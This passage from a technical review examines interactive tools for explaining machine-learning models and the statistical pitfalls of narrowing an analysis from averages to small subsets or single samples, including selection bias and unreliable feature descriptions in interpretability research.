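In the same year, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) came much closer to a full drill-down in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*. They worked with a hospital that wanted to use the drugs ordered in the emergency department to predict whether a patient would be admitted. One of their models was a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. To explain a prediction, a program removes drugs from the patient's record one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal changes the score most, until the prediction flips.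 The explanation is the set of removed drugs. Because these sets can't be averaged as numbers can, the tool groups patients who have the same explanation and counts them.

The analyst starts with a histogram of prediction scores, which also separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Clicking a bar keeps only the patients in that range of scores and lists their explanations. The analyst can filter further by selecting some of these explanations, and can repeat this as often as necessary. A list shows how many patients remain after each filter, and clicking an earlier entry returns to that step. From any explanation, the analyst can open a table of individual patients and their drugs.

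This worked well on a test set of 123,664 patients. The histogram had an unusual concentration at one score, and selecting it revealed 62,776 patients with no recorded medication, about half of the total. The hospital had nevertheless admitted 11,394 of them, so the team suspected a recording error. An earlier dataset had contained no such patients. When the team removed them from the new one, the best model's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.80. (The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home.)

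Another example, from the earlier dataset, goes all the way down to individual records. The most common explanation was sodium chloride, a salt solution given through a drip. It applied to 313 patients, of whom the hospital admitted 99. The tool compares each such group with the rest of the patients who remain after filtering, in this case 1,888 patients with 525 admissions. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{99/214}{525/1363} \approx 1.2$$

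and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.56. Since the interval includes 1, the group's admission rate is not clearly different from that of the others. Yet the network predicted admission for some of these patients and discharge for others. The individual records explained why: it predicted discharge for patients who had received only the salt solution and admission for those who had received other drugs with it.

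After each filter, the tool updates the counts and odds ratios but leaves the explanations unchanged, which corresponds to re-averaging. But it also computes a new ranking of the drugs by how well they separate the predictions for the patients in the final table, which is closer to refitting.

Krause and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs features that people can interpret, so it would not work on the pixels of the horse photographs. It also handles only two outcomes, and the explanations can take hours to prepare even for a small dataset. The evidence for its usefulness comes from a case study in which a machine learning expert and a doctor found real problems in their data, but both were co-authors who had helped to design the tool.

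*Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs* (Wang, Wang and Ma, 2020) presents ViSFA, a tool for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The networks in the paper also have an attention mechanism, which gives each step a weight between 0 and 1. ViSFA treats this weight as the step's contribution to the prediction, although its developers concede that the weights are noisy. An analyst can click on a histogram of the weights to keep only the steps whose weights fall in a certain range, such as the top 10%.

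The analyst selects steps this way, not samples. In data on an online course, for instance, each sample is a student and each step is a day. A student whose weights are mostly low stays in the data, but most of that student's days become blank. The tool then regroups the remaining sequences and redraws its charts of how a feature changes over time, which is a form of refitting. Analysts can also select whole students by their education or position on a map, but Wang and colleagues describe no view that explains the prediction for one student.

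The filter revealed patterns that did not appear in charts of the raw data on how often students visited the page of assessment questions. In one network, once only the top 10% of days remained, the chart for students who failed showed no visits between day 30 and day 80. In another, the high weights all fell within the first 180 of 285 days. The developers tested the second pattern by retraining that network on those days alone, and reported a 4% improvement in accuracy.

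However, ViSFA is a poor tool for finding rare cases because it can remove outliers (sequences that resemble no others) before it draws the charts. A similar step in the horse example might discard the 25 photographs with the copyright tag as noise. A slider lets the analyst remove fewer outliers, but only an analyst who suspects that something is missing would think to use it. Apart from the course data, the evaluation consists of one medical dataset and comments from one domain scientist. She found the charts informative but could not confirm what caused the changes in antibiotic doses they showed.

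ViRelAy is better at finding rare cases, and its developers demonstrated it on the real horse photographs. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) present it with two companion programs in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*. One computes attributions, for example with LRP. The other places samples with similar attributions near each other on a map and sorts them into clusters. In ViRelAy, the analyst chooses a class, selects a cluster or some points on the map, and sees the corresponding images with their heatmaps.

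The points on the map for birds formed one even cloud, while the map for horses had several small clusters apart from the rest. Every photograph the developers inspected in one of these clusters had the same copyright notice at the bottom. The heatmaps were bright over the notice and sometimes negative over parts of the horse. The other small clusters had different notices.

One clear advantage of the map over a histogram is that the odd photographs stand out without the analyst having to guess what to measure. In the previous section's invented example, the analyst had to think of adding up the attributions in the bottom left corner. But ViRelAy only displays results that the other programs have calculated. It does not average the heatmaps of the selected points, so the analyst has to judge by eye what they have in common. Anders and colleagues also knew about the copyright notices beforehand.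 Their demonstration shows that the fault is visible in the tool, but someone who did not expect it might overlook it.

### From fifty classes to a single image

ChannelExplorer is a recent tool that works with the activations of image networks. In the first version (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025), the user chose some images and then narrowed down within the network, from layers to individual channels. A channel is the grid of activations that one detector produces as it scans the image. The 2026 version by Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also lets the user narrow down the data, from an overview of many classes to single images.

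The tool first reduces each channel to one number per image. By default, it sums the absolute values of all activations in the channel that exceed an automatically chosen threshold. It uses absolute values because activations can be negative at the point where the tool reads them, so positive and negative values within an image could cancel in a signed sum. About 19% of the channels in the image classifier InceptionV3 had negative activations at that point.

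To compare two images $i$ and $j$, the tool lists the most active channels for each, $T_i$ and $T_j$, and calculates the proportion that they share, known as the Jaccard similarity:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

If each list contains 10 channels and 5 are on both, there are 15 different channels in all, so the similarity is 5/15, or 1/3. The tool averages this over pairs of images to get the similarity of two classes, then builds a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar classes. It also draws a map of the images for each layer and a grid showing how strongly each image activates each channel.

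In the main use case, the developers start with 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tree groups them into fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects, although the tool doesn't use the meaning of the labels to build it. The developers select the branch with the animals and narrow it down to ibex, bighorn sheep, bison, ox and cat. With 10 images per class, bison resemble oxen and ibex resemble bighorns. With 20 images per class, the oxen form two clusters on the map. Clicking on the points shows that one cluster is mostly musk oxen and the other mostly bulls. The bison also form two clusters, one in cold surroundings and one in warm surroundings.

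This resembles the drill-down defined earlier, but the number of images per class increases along the way. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues recommend this because more images make the tree more stable. It is good advice, but the images at one step are then not a subset of those at the step before. If a pattern appears only at the later step, the analyst cannot tell whether narrowing revealed it or the additional images did.

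The 2026 version of the tool groups the images in a class by their activations and takes one example from each group, so the analyst never sees a plain average of the class. If 95 of 100 images follow one pattern and 5 follow another, the tool may show one of each, which helps reveal the rare pattern but hides how rare it is. In this use case, the developers sorted all the oxen and bison in the dataset into the new subclasses and checked the results by hand. They then retrained the last layer of the network for 1,002 classes instead of 1,000 without losing accuracy. This shows that the network can distinguish the subclasses, but not that the split improved its performance on the original classes.

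The developers included cats so that the similarity grid would contain a class unlike the others. Adding cats does not change the similarity of bison and oxen, but it can change the colour the tool uses to show it, because the colours depend on the range of values on the screen.

The clearest success involves single images. Among 50 images labelled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, a few that lay far from the main cluster turned out to be photographs of tigers. Anyone can confirm this by looking at the pictures, so the finding does not depend on the quality of the map that led to it. Another use case, which relies on one image, is less convincing. The developers gave Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 100 descriptions of natural and urban scenes, and the results formed two groups on the map. The image from an ambiguous prompt, "A large open space during day", landed near the natural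 scenes. The developers took this as a sign that the generator prefers nature when a prompt is vague, but one prompt is not enough to show such a preference.

The developers tested one kind of finding on much more data than they had inspected. The tool ranks channels by how differently they respond to different classes, and those at the bottom often responded to the borders or corners of images. Removing up to 74% of the channels in one layer of InceptionV3 lowered its score on 50,000 validation images only from 0.500 to 0.498. Two standard pruning methods did about as well on another model, although they removed only 40% of a layer's weights.

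The participants in the evaluation were nine graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning, three of them from fields outside computer science. The abstract calls them "expert users". In one-hour sessions run by one of the developers, they studied 25 images from five classes. All nine agreed that the two kinds of shark were the hardest to tell apart, and all traced the confusion to a similar range of layers. Five chose Persian cats as the class that varied most, and four chose white sharks. The developers had not defined any correct answers, so the results show how far the participants agreed but not whether they were right.

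In the last task, the students picked channels they considered misleading, and removing these did not affect the network. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because all their choices came from the bottom half of the grid, where the tool puts the least useful channels by default, and the network could lose most of that layer anyway. The study also did not test the new way of narrowing down the data, because the students started with the 25 images instead of narrowing down to them.

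### Every interval at once

XALIGN avoids the question of which range to select by showing all of them. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, divide the values of each feature into intervals and average the feature's attributions within each one. If $n_B$ samples have a value of feature $i$ in the interval $B$, the tool calculates

$$m_{i,B} = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{n:\;x_{i,n}\in B} R_{i,n}$$

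Selecting $B$ on a histogram of the feature and re-averaging would give the same number. XALIGN shows these averages in a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each interval, colored red for positive and blue for negative. The user sets the number of intervals and chooses the features and the predicted class. XALIGN shows a separate grid for each of three attribution methods, KernelSHAP, LIME, and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees). A square in each cell shows how many of the model's decision rules involve that interval.

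The paper's model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than a neural network. KernelSHAP and LIME also work on neural networks, but the rules would have to come from a surrogate model.

XALIGN applies only one condition at a time, so attributions can still cancel within an interval. For the product model from the first section, the row for $x_1$ would be all zeros. A second condition, on $x_2$, would reveal the effect, but Kathirgamanathan and colleagues don't describe a way to add one or to inspect the samples within an interval.

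The same problem affects a case study on weather. The forest classifies 2,148 events by whether a weather model, a set of observations or both indicate ice in the clouds. Many of its rules use the minimum height of the event, but the cells for this feature are mostly pale, which means that the average attributions are close to 0. The developers conclude that the forest relies heavily on the feature, but that the feature does not push predictions strongly towards any one class. They may be right, but the cells would also be pale if the feature strongly raised the score for some events in an interval and lowered it for others. Showing the mean absolute attribution as well would distinguish these two cases.

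The three grids are most useful for checking whether a pattern depends on the attribution method. In a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, all three methods associated savings below 100 German marks with a higher predicted risk. All three also showed that being very young raised the predicted risk, but at other ages KernelSHAP showed almost no effect, while TreeSHAP and LIME often showed a reduction. For one attribute, other instalment plans, the attribution methods agreed but the rules indicated the opposite effect, and the developers reasonably advise caution there.

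A cell shows the average attribution and the number of rules, but not the number of applicants. The loan grids use 300 test records, so ten intervals would contain 30 applicants each on average, and some far fewer. Several of the strongest effects are in the intervals for the longest and largest loans, and a reader cannot tell how many applicants those intervals contain.

Three specialists, two in visualization and one in meteorological data, each tried XALIGN on the weather data in a single session. All agreed that they could identify the features behind the predictions, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. All three said it was hard to work out why the model had made a particular prediction, which the developers attribute partly to interactions between features. One would expect this difficulty with a display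 that averages over one feature at a time.

### Explanations in words, and explanations of data

This narrowing down is also useful when the output is a long text. Google's *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) helps developers find out why a new language model does better or worse than an old one. Another language model, acting as the judge, reads both answers to each prompt, scores them and gives its reasons. The tool shows a histogram of scores, win rates for each category of prompt, and the judge's most common reasons in one display. A table contains every prompt with both answers.

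If a developer selects a category such as coding, the tool can recount the reasons for only those prompts or generate a new list of reasons from them. Recounting resembles re-averaging, and generating a new list resembles refitting. The results can differ because a reason that is common only in coding may be missing from the original list. Developers can also combine filters and open a single prompt, but the paper presents the histogram only as a display and does not mention selecting a range of it.

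The explanations are one model's stated reasons for preferring an answer, and they do not show how either of the compared models produced its text. The summary of these reasons, made before any counting, also leaves out the minority view. If four of six ratings favour one answer and two favour the other, the summary covers only the reasons for the four.

More than 400 people at Google used the tool within three months, on over 1,000 comparisons. Kahng and colleagues also watched six regular users analyse their own results for about 45 minutes each. One worked mostly from the bottom up, sorting the table by score and reading the answers on which the new model had done badly. This user noticed that the new model had answered a coding question with code alone, while the old model had added an explanation. Filtering by category turned up several similar cases, and in the list of reasons, "Provide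 clear explanations" favoured the old model. Another participant hid the scores and tried to guess them, to check the judge. A tool that only let users move from the average down to the sample would have suited these users badly.

*Visual Neural Decomposition* (2020) is a boundary case because it uses a neural network to explain a dataset. The network learns to predict one column of a table from the others, and the analyst studies it to learn about the data, so the network's reliability matters only for that purpose. Selecting a range can still go wrong in the same way. If a filter leaves 100 rows above a threshold and 1 below it, for example, any comparison between the two sides depends on that one row.

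### How the tools compare

When an analyst selects samples, the seven tools in the table update averages and counts, refit clusters and maps, or show different samples. According to their developers' descriptions, none of them reruns an attribution method with the selected samples as the reference set, so they would not produce the blank final explanation derived in the previous section.

The parts of a full drill-down on attributions already exist in separate tools. One could adapt ViSFA's clickable histogram to select samples instead of time steps, show average attributions as XALIGN does, and display the last sample's heatmap as in ViRelAy. The nested filters of Krause and colleagues, with the number of remaining samples beside each, would connect these steps. There is less evaluation to build on. The largest user study had nine participants, and none compared people who used the tool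 with people who worked without it.

| Tool | What it plots | What the analyst can select | What changes after a selection | Selection within a selection | Reaches one sample | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiVis | Average activations; map of samples | Subsets defined by conditions; single samples | Average activations | Not described | Yes, with its activations | Sessions with three Facebook staff |
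| Krause and colleagues | Histogram of prediction scores; list of explanations | A bar of the histogram; groups with the same explanation | Counts, odds ratios and ranking of features | Yes | Yes, with its features and explanation | Case study with two co-authors |
| ViSFA | Histogram of attention weights; charts over time | Ranges of weights (time steps only); groups of samples | Clusters and charts | Not described | Not described | Two datasets; comments from one scientist |
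| ViRelAy | Map of samples by attribution | A class; clusters or points within it | Images and heatmaps on display; no average | Only from class to cluster or points | Yes, with its heatmap | Demonstration on a known fault |
| ChannelExplorer | Tree of classes; map, similarities and activations of images | Classes, branches of the tree, points | Tree, map and clusters | Yes, by class | Yes, with its activations | Four use cases; nine graduate students |
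| XALIGN | Average attribution in each interval of a feature | Features, predicted class, number of intervals | Average in each interval | Not described | Not described | Two case studies; three specialists |
| LLM Comparator | Histogram of the judge's scores; win rates; reasons | Categories of prompts; single prompts | Counts of reasons; list of reasons on request | Yes, by combining filters | Yes, with the judge's reasons | Over 400 users; six observed |

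## What a small subset or a single sample can show

The drill-down in the horse example ended with 25 photographs whose bottom left corners had a mean attribution of 2.6. With a fixed network and a method such as LRP, which returns the same attributions on every run, this mean is exact for those 25 photographs, and looking at more photographs would not improve it. If an analyst uses it to estimate the mean for unseen photographs of the same kind, the estimate has a sampling error, because another 25 such photographs would have a somewhat different mean.

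Which claim matters depends on the job. An engineer cleaning up a fixed training set needs to know only what is in it, while one who wants to predict how the network will treat next year's photographs has to generalise. With KernelSHAP or LIME, even the claim about the 25 photographs is inexact, because the attributions can vary from run to run. More computation per sample reduces this variation but not the sampling error.

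### How the error grows as the subset shrinks

Suppose an analyst draws $n$ samples at random from a large population in which the attributions of one feature have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error is the typical distance between the mean of such a draw and the mean of the population:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1, narrowing a selection from 400 samples to 25 quadruples the standard error of the mean from 0.05 to 0.2, and narrowing it to a single sample raises the error to 1. The true mean lies within two standard errors of the observed mean in about 95% of draws, which is a margin of about 0.4 for 25 samples.

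The figure for a single sample assumes that the analyst already knows the standard deviation. Normally it has to come from the samples themselves. If their attributions are $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with mean $\bar{y}$, the usual estimate is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \bar{y})^2$$

With one sample, the mean is the sample's own attribution, so the sum of squared deviations and $n - 1$ are both 0. The standard deviation is therefore undefined, and a single heatmap can't show how much others of its kind differ from it. The analyst can use the standard deviation of the larger group from the previous step, but only by assuming that the narrower group varies as much.

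An estimated standard error can also be far too small when a few samples account for most of the mean. In the horse example, the 25 photographs with bright corners raised the mean of the 400 from about 0.1 to 0.26. A random draw of 25 from the 400 would miss all the photographs with bright corners about 19% of the time. Every attribution in such a draw would be close to 0.1, so the estimated standard error would be tiny, and the analyst would be confident in a mean less than half the true one.

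Patterns that an analyst judges by eye need a different calculation, because each photograph either shows the pattern or does not. If a proportion $p$ of the population shows it, then $n$ random samples all show it with probability $p^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% one-sided confidence:

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten samples, $p$ is 0.74, so a pattern that appears in all ten randomly chosen photographs may still be absent from about a quarter of all such photographs.

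| Random samples | Standard error of the mean (standard deviation 1) | Lowest compatible rate if every sample shows the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% |

These figures assume random draws, so they are a best case. In a drill-down, the analyst selects samples because of their values, and often chooses the subset with the most striking average out of many, which exaggerates the effect.

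People tend to expect far more of small samples than the table justifies. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (2013) asked psychologists to imagine an experiment on 20 subjects with a significant result that supported their theory. The result was 2.23 standard errors from zero, above the 1.96 needed for significance. The psychologists were asked how likely ten more subjects, analysed alone, were to give a significant result on a one-tailed test in the predicted direction.

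The median answer was 85%, but the chance is slightly less than even if the effect is real and exactly as large as it first appeared. With half as many subjects, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so the expected result is only $2.23/\sqrt{2} = 1.58$ standard errors from zero, below the 1.64 required for significance in one direction. The "law of small numbers" is Tversky and Kahneman's ironic name for the belief that a small random sample closely resembles its population. An analyst who holds this belief will take ten similar heatmaps as proof of a general rule, and may also drop a real effect because the next ten photographs don't show it.

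### What one sample can prove

One sample is enough to show that something happens. If erasing the copyright tag from a single photograph makes the horse score drop sharply, the network relied on the tag in at least that case, so it does not always recognise horses by the animal's shape. One tiger among the "tiger cats" that Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues inspected proves that the label is sometimes wrong.

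One example is enough for some purposes. If a rule forbids a lender's model to use an applicant's postcode, a single application whose score changes with the postcode shows a breach, however rare such cases are. A photograph in which the network ignores the tag shows much less, because it refutes only the claim that the network always relies on the tag. The network may still rely on it sometimes.

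One sample cannot show what is usual. An analyst who reaches it by drilling down from an average may mistake it for an illustration of that average, even when the two differ greatly. In the product model from the first section, the mean attribution of each input is 0, but every sample has an attribution of +1/2 or −1/2, so no sample resembles the mean. It is better to open several randomly chosen samples from the same subset and mark the position of each in the histogram.

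### Exact attributions can credit the wrong feature

Even a claim about one sample depends on the quality of the attribution behind it. At NeurIPS 2025, Amoukou and Brunel proposed that, at a minimum, an attribution should assign zero to any feature that neither influences the output for that sample nor depends statistically on a feature that does. They argue that Shapley values and LIME violate this condition, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact.

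Their switching model, introduced earlier, shows how large the misplaced credit can be. In the version they tested, the output is $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative and $x_3 + x_4$ when it is positive, and each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Take a sample with a negative $x_6$, so that the model ignores $x_3$. To find the Shapley value of $x_3$, consider when it arrives:

- If $x_3$ arrives after $x_6$, the program already knows that $x_3$ is irrelevant, and the expected output does not move.
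- If $x_3$ arrives before $x_6$, half of the reference samples have a positive $x_6$ and do use $x_3$, so the expected output moves by $x_3/2$.

Each case accounts for half of the possible orders, so the Shapley value of $x_3$ is $x_3/4$. By the same reasoning, the value of $x_1$ is $3x_1/4$. The irrelevant feature $x_3$ therefore outranks the relevant feature $x_1$ whenever $|x_3| > 3|x_1|$, which happens in one sample out of six. More samples or more computing time would not change this. LIME has a similar problem when its random variations of the sample include some with a positive $x_6$, because $x_3$ does affect the output there.

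Amoukou and Brunel prove that Shapley values can credit irrelevant features in any model that applies different linear formulas in different box-shaped regions. They add that similar problems arise for continuous piecewise linear functions, which include networks built from the units described in the first section. Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Learning $x_3$ does change the expected output relative to a population in which $x_6$ could have been positive, but an analyst who reads the attributions as a list of the features the network used for this sample will be wrong.

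In their experiment on this model, they set $x_6$ aside and checked whether the two features with the largest attributions were the two that the model had used. Shapley values filled 41% of these top-two places correctly, and LIME filled 53%. The result for Shapley values is surprisingly low, since the exact values derived above would fill about 80% correctly, so the flaw is real but cannot fully explain it.

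Their own method, R-LOCO, scored 97%. It works in four steps:

1. Fit one predictor with all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each sample, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. Group the samples for which these losses are similar.
4. Average the losses within each group, and use the averages as the explanation of every member.

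R-LOCO therefore explains a single sample by the mean of a small subset. This removes much of the noise in individual losses, but the mean still has a standard error. Amoukou and Brunel found that results were reliable only when the groups contained enough samples. Every sample in a group also gets the same explanation, so the explanation doesn't show how an unusual sample differs from the others.

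The losses have no sign either, so the method fails on the product model. With either $x_1$ or $x_2$ removed, the best prediction is 0 for every sample, so the squared error is always 1 and R-LOCO puts all four samples in one group. Amoukou and Brunel describe an equivalent failure and suggest adding the signed difference between the two predictions. In the product model, this separates samples with output 1 from those with output −1, but (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) stay in the same group even though they respond in opposite ways to a change in $x_1$.

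### The ten strongest activations

Activations don't divide credit in this way, but analysts often interpret them from very few samples. To find out what a unit responds to, they commonly sort a dataset by the unit's activation and read the inputs with the highest values. In drill-down terms, they select the upper end of a histogram and go straight to single samples.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can go badly wrong. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and its final layer has 768 units. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through it from four collections of text: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a broader selection from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each unit they studied, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly.

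Unit 221's top sentences had an obvious theme in each dataset, which made the unit look easy to interpret, but the three themes were unrelated. On Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

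To measure how often this happens, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for a unit, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a weighted sum of all the units with arbitrary weights), and the rest contained sentences picked at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
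|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top sentences clearly have more in common than random ones. The number of sets is small (the 80% is 20 sets out of 25), but the gap between 80% and 14% is far too wide to be due to chance. However, arbitrary directions produced patterns as often as real units did, so a pattern among the top ten is no evidence that the unit has a special role. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

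Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in one have little in common with those in another. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the direction means anything. Finally, some annotators see patterns very readily. One found an average of 1.6 per set, while another found 0.56.

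A few odd sentences also contributed. The 1% of Quora sentences most unlike the others accounted for 48% of all places in the top tens, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left them out.

They also tried a test that used every sentence. For each unit, they divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this should happen by chance for 1.7% of combinations of unit and word, but it happened for 23% to 30%. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of combinations, which is also far above chance, because four independent coincidences would almost never occur together. So some units do respond to the same thing in all four collections, but looking at the ten strongest activations is a poor way to find out which.

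### Examples from the whole range of activations

Researchers now often study learned features instead of single units. These features are internal to the model, unlike the input features discussed so far. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at any point in a text. There can be hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually have another language model describe them, often using only the examples that activate each feature most strongly.

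Describing a feature from only its top examples is risky if the feature responds to more than one thing. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), when one meaning dominates, such descriptions almost always capture that meaning alone. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature in an image model whose highest-activation images all showed a tennis ball. At lower activations, the images showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. Someone who looked only at the highest activations would conclude that the feature detects tennis balls. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in language models, too, different concepts often activate the same unit at different strengths, with limited overlap.

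*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) tests the alternative most directly. A language model wrote descriptions of more than 500 learned features, each from 40 short passages. These were either the passages that activated the feature most strongly, a random sample of all passages that activated it, or an equal number from each tenth of its activation range. A second model used each description to predict which of 200 other passages would activate the feature. Of these, 100 did activate it, ten from each tenth of the range, and the other 100 did not.

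Descriptions based on examples from the whole range scored higher on average, and it made little difference whether the selection was random or balanced. Descriptions based on the top examples were more concise and better at ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range sometimes produced descriptions too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues also point out that they would have missed the difference if they had tested only on the strongest examples. Many earlier evaluations used only those examples, so they could not have shown that descriptions based on them miss weaker activations.

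Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, made the same criticism of studies on image models in which people judge whether a description fits a unit's top images. They instead measured the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the described concept across all images. The best method described a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It beat newer methods that rely on language models, including one that works from the top images. This is weaker evidence than the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, because the methods differ in more than whether they use the top images.

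Looking at the whole range is expensive if people have to do it. To label every image for one description would cost about $600, and a small random selection often contains no example of a rare concept. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, 100 random images will miss it nine times out of ten. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which shows the most informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of choosing image $x$ in an even-handed draw and $q(x)$ is the probability actually used, the average of a quantity $h$ over $m$ chosen images becomes

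$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much. This method cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30. A drill-down tool could use the same method to show mostly samples with high attributions, include some from the rest of the histogram, and still estimate how common a pattern is. A list of the top ten can't be corrected this way, because the other samples had no chance of appearing on it.

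Some current tools sample more widely. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for checking the descriptions of 16,384 learned features. For each feature, the tool takes five examples from each quarter of the activation range. Twenty examples are still few, and the choice of examples can matter a great deal.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the process of describing and scoring about 250 learned features with different random draws of activating examples. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

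$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means that every draw gives a feature the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Across two language models and four kinds of score, the highest value was 0.35, and half were slightly below zero, which can happen when the share is estimated from data. For one kind of score on the smaller model, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation. For three of the four kinds of score, the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

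The average score over all features changed much less, as the standard error formula predicts, because a mean over 250 features is about 16 times as precise as a single score. A stable average therefore doesn't show that the score of any one feature is reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw as the easiest check, and an analyst can do the same by inspecting a second random handful of samples from a subset.

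### Inputs that ought to activate a feature

Sampling from the whole range of activations still leaves out the inputs on which a feature is inactive. If every example is about watermelons, a reader will assume that the feature responds to watermelons in general, but it may be inactive on most texts about them.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) looked for such gaps by having a language model write ten new passages similar to each feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of their new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples, so poor imitation explains few of the failures. Most features did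 well, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly 80% of their original selection, mainly features that were rarely active or stopped responding when the examples were shortened.

The gaps can follow a pattern that the examples do not reveal. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) studied learned features of Google's language model Gemma-3-27B. Each feature's description named a subject, such as "political leaders", and each feature was active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. In a late layer, the features failed to activate for 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian translations. Karne acknowledges that part of this difference comes from choosing features that were already active for the English originals.

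That objection does not apply to a comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. The same sentences, converted letter by letter, went unnoticed 25.6% of the time in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. In a manual check, the descriptions mostly fitted the features' own top examples, so someone who read only those examples would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

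## How selecting a range changes the data being explained

A range selection is not random, so it usually causes selection bias, a systematic difference between the selected samples and the population that a conclusion is about. In the horse example, the 400 photographs with the highest scores have a mean corner attribution of 0.26, compared with 0.02 for all 10,000. A larger dataset would not reduce this bias. With ten times as many photographs, the top 4% would number 4,000 and the sampling error of their mean would shrink to about a third of its size, but the mean would stay near 0.26.

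A survey on COVID-19 vaccination in India shows how little size can help. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, compared it with official records. About 25,000 Facebook users answered each week, and the survey overestimated the vaccinated share of adults by 37 percentage points on average. A telephone survey designed to be representative had about 2,700 respondents and was off by 14 points. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for such errors:

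$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{y}_{\text{population}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma$$

Here $n$ of the $N$ people are in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and being in the sample. In a random draw, $\rho$ is almost exactly 0. In the Facebook survey it was only about 0.004, but the square root was about 224, so the error was nearly 0.9 standard deviations. A random sample of two people would have been as accurate. An analyst who selects a range usually creates a much larger correlation on purpose.

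### Variables that move with the selected one

Selecting on one variable also shifts the variables related to it, including ones not shown on the screen. If a second variable rises or falls linearly with the first and their correlation is $r$, moving the mean of the first by $d$ standard deviations moves the mean of the second by $rd$ standard deviations. For example, if the horse scores follow a bell curve, the top 4% average 2.15 standard deviations above the mean. The mean of any property of the photographs with a correlation of 0.3 to the score, such as the amount of grass in the picture, moves by about 0.65 standard deviations.

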